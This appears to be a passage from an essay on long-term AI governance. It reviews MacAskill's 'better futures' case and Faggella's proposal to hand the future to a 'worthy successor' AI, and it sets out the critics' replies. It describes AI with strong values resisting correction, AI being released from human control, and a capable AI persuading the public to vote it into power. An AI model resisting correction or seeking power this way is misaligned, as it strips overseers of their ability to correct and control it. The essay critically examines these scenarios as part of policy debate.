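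AI could also improve the decisions themselves. MacAskill recommends building AI tools for checking facts, forecasting, negotiating and advising politicians sooner than the market would. An independent agency could rate models on whether they help people reach accurate beliefs, as credit agencies rate borrowers. Donors could pay for AI systems to study long-term strategy as soon as they are good enough. MacAskill thinks governments are more likely to use AI advice too little than too much, because procurement is slow and officials distrust AI. That seems right for most ministries. But a government that relied on one company's model for strategic advice would give that company a new way to influence the state, so the rule about using several suppliers should apply here too.

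### Can anyone do much about it?

MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his position. He is confident only that work on flourishing and work on survival are comparable in priority, not that flourishing deserves more. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* compares the two by multiplying estimates of their relative scale, neglectedness and tractability. It puts the scale of the flourishing problem at 1.9 to 9,801 times that of survival, with a central guess of about 100. It also estimates that flourishing is perhaps ten to 100 times more neglected and perhaps ten to 100 times harder to make progress on.

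With the least favourable figure in each range, work on flourishing is worth 1.9 × 10/100, or about a fifth as much as work on survival. With the most favourable, it is worth 9,801 × 100/10, or about 98,000 times as much. A range this wide can justify more research, but a government can't use it to decide how to divide a budget.

The estimates are also less independent than the multiplication assumes. Few people work on extrasolar property rights because hardly anybody cares about them, which is also a reason to expect little success in changing the law. Work on survival has large potential support, because most people don't want to die and will support measures against a danger once they understand it. Laboratories can also do much of the technical work on survival by themselves, while AI rights and space law need governments to agree.

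MacAskill and his colleagues reply that AI safety looked just as hopeless a decade or so ago, when only a couple of organisations worked on it. Research and new institutions made it tractable. This is a fair precedent for building a field, but AI safety took years to develop. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* accepts that the neglected work looks best if AGI is at least three years away. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 should concentrate on measures that can work immediately, such as rules against AI-assisted coups.

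### Are open options neutral?

In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein calls MacAskill's earlier book, at its best, "an exercise in not knowing". The book compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Viatopia is similarly modest, but a society has to decide which options to keep open and who maintains them, and those decisions depend on values.

MacAskill's primary goods are not equally useful to everyone. Some religious communities think that great wealth and rapid technological change destroy the way of life they want to preserve. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Nagel similarly objected that Rawls's original list served individualistic plans of life better than communal ones. Keeping the option of settling the galaxy also requires developing the means to do it, which someone who wants the stars left alone may see as a threat. And a society in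 which "better arguments" win needs some way of recognising them.

MacAskill can answer that every policy favours some values, and that viatopia favours fewer than any blueprint does. That is true, and it makes viatopia a reasonable compromise among people who disagree, though not a neutral one. One reader of the January essay objected that "we" have never agreed on anything important, so expecting agreement on a waystation is utopian too. A viatopia would probably need to explicitly protect people who want to opt out, as in the philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal for many communities that anyone is free to leave.

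Another reader asked whether society should remain a viatopia forever, never committing to a final answer. That would guard against settling on a mistake. But some good futures may require irreversible commitments, and a society that refused to make them would rule out those futures.

### When flourishing conflicts with survival

Many measures serve both aims. Slowing an intelligence explosion gives researchers more time to make AI safe and everyone else more time to decide how to use it. Preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic protects existing democracies, which survivors of a collapse might not rebuild.

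Other measures involve a trade-off between surviving and reaching a good future. A single worldwide AGI project would make a dangerous race less likely but put enormous power in one place, so MacAskill favours it less than someone concerned only with survival would. He also wants AI systems to have good values of their own and to push back when their users behave badly. If such a system took over, it might at least treat people well. But many safety researchers would rather build systems that always accept correction, because a system with strong values might resist attempts to change those values. MacAskill admits that this trade-off could be serious.

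The model implies that we should accept a disturbing amount of risk. With *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, one percentage point of flourishing is worth eight points of survival. A policy that raised *F* from 10% to 12% and cut the chance of survival from 80% to 70% would count as an improvement under the model, since 0.7 × 12% is 8.4% and the starting value was 8%. The policy would add ten percentage points to the chance of killing everyone alive, in return for a two-point gain in *F*, which nobody can measure.

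MacAskill does not recommend such exchanges. He says people should not always maximise value whatever the means, and that obligations to people alive today generally favour survival. A government could turn this into a rule by using the two-factor model to choose between policies that are about equally safe, and never to justify extra danger. The rule would exclude few of his proposals, since expiry clauses, delayed claims in space and buying military AI from several suppliers add little to the risk of extinction. Giving AI systems rights early, or training them to follow their own moral judgment, would have to wait until researchers could show that people could still correct them.

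## Choosing a posthuman successor: Faggella's proposal

MacAskill would leave humanity's destination open until people understand more. Daniel Faggella, founder of the AI market research firm Emerj, thinks people should start choosing it now. He wants governance to steer towards a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. His essay *A Worthy Successor* presents creating such a successor as the purpose of AGI. He was already discussing the idea in 2024, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*.

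### From evolution to succession

Much of the reasoning also appears in an essay on arms races that Faggella wrote after Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI. In *The International Governance of AI*, Faggella claims that every species either dies out or evolves into something else, so the most intelligent beings will eventually not be human, whatever anyone does. He thinks of technology as a faster kind of evolution, which people may be able to slow but cannot stop, so the best they can do is guide it.

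Faggella also argues that human beings matter because of their rich consciousness and their ability to understand and create. Other minds could have far more of these capacities, and he thinks they would then matter more. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium on worthy successors that he held in New York in September 2025. In his talk there, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it, and suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, people should let it.

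Someone could agree that humanity will change and that other minds might be more valuable, and still want people to stay in charge. To reach his conclusion, Faggella also has to assume that the most valuable mind should rule, or at least that people ought to step aside for it.

### What would make a successor worthy

Faggella has two main criteria for a successor. The first is consciousness, because a machine that spread through the galaxy without feeling anything would have let the flame go out. The second is autopoiesis, a term from biology for a system's ability to maintain and remake itself, which Faggella applies to a mind that keeps developing new abilities and new kinds of value. A blissful mind that could not adapt would fail the second criterion and might not survive for long.

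Faggella's interviews show how much people sympathetic to the idea can differ. In the sixth, *Joscha Bach*, he asks which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future. Bach, a cognitive scientist, would build an AI able to play "the longest games", pursuing its aims over enormous stretches of time. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in *On the Future* (2018) that a world of machines without consciousness would be bleak, but that people might welcome being succeeded by conscious ones. Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, hopes for a great variety of minds and values. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, considers a range of good posthuman futures instead of a single ideal. Kristian Rönn, who wrote *The Darwinian Trap*, wants a blissful successor free of the ruthless competition that shaped life on Earth.

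These ideals would sometimes lead to different choices of successor. A mind built for the longest games might have to compete hard to stay in them, and Rönn wants life to escape that competition. The variety Sandberg wants is hard to reconcile with a single successor that controls everything. A government asked to steer towards a worthy successor would first have to decide which of these views to accept.

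### The political matrix

Faggella sorts opinions on a grid he calls the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix. One axis covers how far intelligence should go beyond present-day humans. *Preservation* keeps humanity much as it is, *progression* allows enhancement and stronger AI with people still in charge, and *ascension* lets posthuman minds take over. The other axis covers who decides, from central control through cooperation to freedom for anyone to build. The table gives an example policy for each combination.

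| | Central control | Cooperation | Freedom to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | One power forbids posthuman AI everywhere | States agree on a ban and inspect one another | People may refuse AI but cannot stop others building it |
| Progression | One government develops AI under its own officials | States permit stronger AI in agreed steps | Companies compete to sell AI that people direct |
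| Ascension | One state or company picks the successor | States agree on criteria and hand over when an AI meets them | Anyone builds, and competition picks the successor |

Faggella favours ascension through cooperation. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, also favours ascension, but by building advanced AI as fast as possible. Aguirre, who proposes keeping the future human, favours preservation through cooperation. Faggella and Aguirre could therefore support the same inspections this year, although they have opposite long-term goals. Faggella and Verdon would probably vote against each other.

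The matrix leaves out time, which matters here because someone might want people to stay in charge for the next thousand years and have no objection to posthuman rulers after that. Viatopia also does not fit neatly into any row, since its point is to put off choosing one.

### Why he wants countries to cooperate

Faggella expects people and governments always to act in their own interest, so he considers an arms race the default for any powerful technology. A war fought with AGI and enhanced soldiers could kill everyone and leave no successor. If one side won, its AI would inherit the world because it was the strongest, whether or not it was worthy.

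Faggella proposes a global body with two functions, steering and transparency. Steering means keeping an up-to-date map of possible futures, with public support, and marking which ones people prefer. Transparency means setting standards for lawful development and detecting stockpiles, aggression and "foolhardy development". He expects this to be far more complex than nuclear non-proliferation. To draw the map, governments would start with their most distant goals, work back to scenarios for the next 100 to 200 years and then the next 20 to 60, and decide which policies to adopt now. He also suggests better machine translation and student exchanges to build trust across borders.

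When he wrote this, Faggella expected extremely powerful AI between about 2040 and 2060. On a short timeline the order would have to change, because inspectors would be needed before governments could agree on a map of the next two centuries. Faggella accepts that they may never agree on one. He calls agreement on humanity's ultimate goals "probably impossible" and doubts that a bureaucracy could keep up with the technology. These doubts weaken the case for steering more than the case for transparency, because inspectors can find a secret data centre without any agreement on humanity's ultimate goals.

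The essay does not call outright for slower development, though Faggella thinks it may be possible and wants to deter recklessness. His goal gives a stronger reason for patience than he states. On Ord's figures, waiting a century would lose almost none of the reachable galaxies. The greater danger is that something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. If that risk were 0.1% a year, civilisation would have about a 90% chance of surviving the century. If an AI built today had a 50% chance of being worthy, a century of research would then have to raise that chance above about 55% to justify the wait. If the risk were 1% a year, research would have to achieve the same improvement within about ten years. This calculation counts only the successor's future, so people who also care about those alive today would have further reasons to hurry or to wait.

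A defender of humanity could support the same precautions as Faggella, including inspections, limits on AI that improves itself and research on machine consciousness. They would disagree once developers had a system that seemed safe. The defender would want guarantees that people could always correct it, while Faggella would eventually want to release it from human control.

Some supporters of succession have no reason to join this coalition. Faggella concedes that an ungoverned struggle might produce a more capable AI, better at surviving and filling the galaxy, so anyone who values only a successor's power might prefer the struggle. His case for cooperation depends on caring about the successor's experiences and about the people who would live through the transition.

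### How many people want this

Vox describes the view as highly influential and no longer fringe. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American AI policy attended the New York symposium. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement, and the guests disagreed with each other. Some wanted to enhance humans instead of replacing them. A biologist hoped to merge people with AI, and thought only a select group would survive the change. A researcher at a large AI company said he would accept human extinction because AI trained on human writing would preserve something of the human spirit.

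Other reporting suggests the group is small. The journalist Jasmine Sun has spent time at AI researchers' parties and conferences and interviewed many of them off the record. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* attributes the hope for a world of machines to only "a few" of them. Most seem to have more ordinary motives, including optimism about what AI can do for people and fear of being left behind. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, repeats the writer David A. Price's name for the few, the "cheerful apocalyptics". Some of them are well placed. Google's co-founder Larry Page was one as early as 2015, when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for wanting to keep humans in charge.

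A small group would matter less if succession required a vote. It matters more when a few companies could build the successor themselves.

### The human-first reply

Former congressman Brad Carson told the other guests at the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Miotti of ControlAI also wants a future that keeps people first.

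Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI research, made a similar case in an essay he posted on 22 November 2026. The essay is titled "Superintelligence is Arriving", according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control*. Wang argues that AI now has enough raw intelligence to surpass people in every field and mainly lacks practical know-how. His main example is that a mathematician used Anthropic's Claude to find a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. Wang thinks AI research is much easier than proving the hypothesis, so he expects models to automate it and begin improving themselves.

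Meta's Alexandr Wang finds it hard to imagine people controlling a system that improves itself without limits, or one 1,000 times more capable than they are. He accuses his industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his alternative, a technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment". The next day he pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model as evidence that leaders still have choices. He added that Mark Zuckerberg wanted every laboratory to use most of its computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI with AI (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

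Wang's position is hard to reconcile with his job. If nobody could control a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people, building one would mean handing over control, whatever its makers intended. He should therefore favour a firm limit on capability, but he leads a laboratory named for superintelligence and does not say whether Meta's own work is part of the "default path" he rejects. Zuckerberg's suggestion would not provide such a limit, because a company that kept only a tenth of its computing power for self-improvement would, after expanding tenfold, use as much for that purpose as it once had in total.

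The essay also doesn't really answer Faggella, who asks whether losing control would still be bad if the machines were better than us. It explains how people might lose control, but assumes that this would be bad.

### The argument over Anthropic

Three days after Wang's post, the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to Dario Amodei thought people would and should hand authority over to superintelligent AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources, and adds that Anthropic disputed it. The report is weak evidence of what the company believes, but Amodei responded to it with a useful argument.

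NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints his reply. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks legitimacy and self-determination should come first even if it is true, and that the same argument rules out government by AI. This answers Faggella more directly than Wang does, because it applies even to a wise and benevolent successor, which would have no right to govern people who had not chosen it.

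Amodei distinguishes this from letting AI do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In practice, though, enough of these jobs could add up to the same thing. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, imagines a company whose AI does the research, negotiates the contracts and allocates the capital better than any human team. If people only slow the company down, its owners will hand control to the AI. If this happens across the economy, the result is gradual disempowerment. That should trouble Faggella as much as Amodei, because competition would select the machines that earned the most, without anyone having asked whether they were conscious.

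### Does change justify replacement?

The claim that species die out or evolve is true, but "evolve" covers very different futures. In a million years, our descendants might be as unlike us as we are unlike our distant ancestors, with each generation raising the next. An AI that a company built this decade and put in charge would also count as evolution in Faggella's sense, yet the people it displaced would have good reason to see the two futures differently. We also can't infer much about when something should end from the fact that it must, just as hardly anyone concludes from their own mortality that they might as well die now.

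Faggella can reply that waiting is not neutral, because rivals will soon build posthuman minds unless somebody organises an alternative. That may be right, but it is a forecast about politics and does not follow from evolution. A treaty could stop those rivals, and people who believe that succession is inevitable are less likely to negotiate one. His advice is most useful if prevention fails, so criteria for a good successor are worth having even for people who intend to prevent succession.

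### Judging a machine's worth

Nobody can yet tell whether a machine is conscious. People infer that others have feelings partly because others have brains like their own and behave as they do. A language model has no such brain, and it learned to describe feelings from human descriptions, so it could write movingly about pain whether or not it felt any. Survival and intelligence are much easier to measure, so an institution choosing a worthy successor would be tempted to rely on them and assume that the successor is conscious.

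Expected-value reasoning strengthens this temptation. Suppose a successor's future would be worth 100 times as much as a human one if the successor were conscious, and nothing if it were not. With a 5% chance of consciousness, handing over would appear five times as good as keeping human rule, despite a 95% chance of a worthless future. If the promised value were larger, an even smaller chance of consciousness would seem to justify a handover. A careful supporter of succession would therefore demand strong evidence of consciousness before any handover, however large the promised gain.

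Even a reliable test of consciousness would not settle how much a machine mattered. Vox objects that value is always value *to someone*, and that human beings are valuable to themselves. Page's charge of speciesism is the natural reply, since a conscious machine's suffering would be bad for the machine whatever it was made of. That is a strong reason to treat such a machine well but not much of a reason to let it rule. Most people think they owe animals protection from cruelty but not a share in government, and they could likewise owe a superintelligence fair treatment without owing it power. Faggella writes that there is no universal "right" in morality. If so, a successor can be more valuable only by somebody's standards, and people who don't share those standards have no obvious reason to make way for it.

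### Whose consent

Faggella's definition appears to require consent, because a successor is worthy only if "you" would gladly prefer its rule, but it is unclear who "you" refers to. A few dozen guests at a symposium might prefer a particular AI while nearly everyone else was horrified. If the definition required the agreement of a large majority of humanity, it would rule out any handover in the near future and be far less radical than it first appears.

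Consent is even harder to obtain if, as Faggella believes, people always pursue their own interests, because they then won't step aside for a better mind unless they gain from it. He accepts this and wants an international order that brings broad benefits to humanity. He mentions an end to extreme poverty and the possibility of preserving people's minds for a long time in blissful virtual worlds. Succession would then be an exchange rather than a sacrifice, but people would have to rely on the successor to keep its side of the deal after they had lost the power to enforce it.

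Critics make a similar complaint about AI companies today. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a truly democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AGI at all. Anthropic once invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it trains Claude on, but this gave them no say in whether the company's AI should exist. Amodei has since told CBS that he could imagine some joint governance by elected governments, which would take years. The objection applies more strongly to Faggella's proposal, because the public has not agreed to be governed by AGI, or even to its being built.

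Asking the public later may not solve the problem, because an AI capable enough to run the world would probably be persuasive enough to win a referendum on whether it should. A vote in its favour would therefore prove little. Governments would have to settle the rules for any such decision while people could still say no.

### Choosing too early

Any successor powerful enough to steer the future would be very hard to remove, so choosing one early could lock in the choosers' mistakes. Faggella could answer that an autopoietic mind would keep developing new values and so correct those mistakes. It might, but it could also develop values that people would not recognise as good, and its makers could not check beforehand which would happen.

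Supporters of succession can fairly add that permanently refusing it would also be a kind of lock-in. If conscious machines could one day live far better lives than ours, a law that kept humans in charge forever might prevent most of the good the universe could contain. Such a law might even count as an existential catastrophe under the definition that refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life". This is a good argument against an irreversible ban, but it doesn't require anyone to choose a successor now. Humans can still hand over power later if they wait, but they may never get it back once they do.
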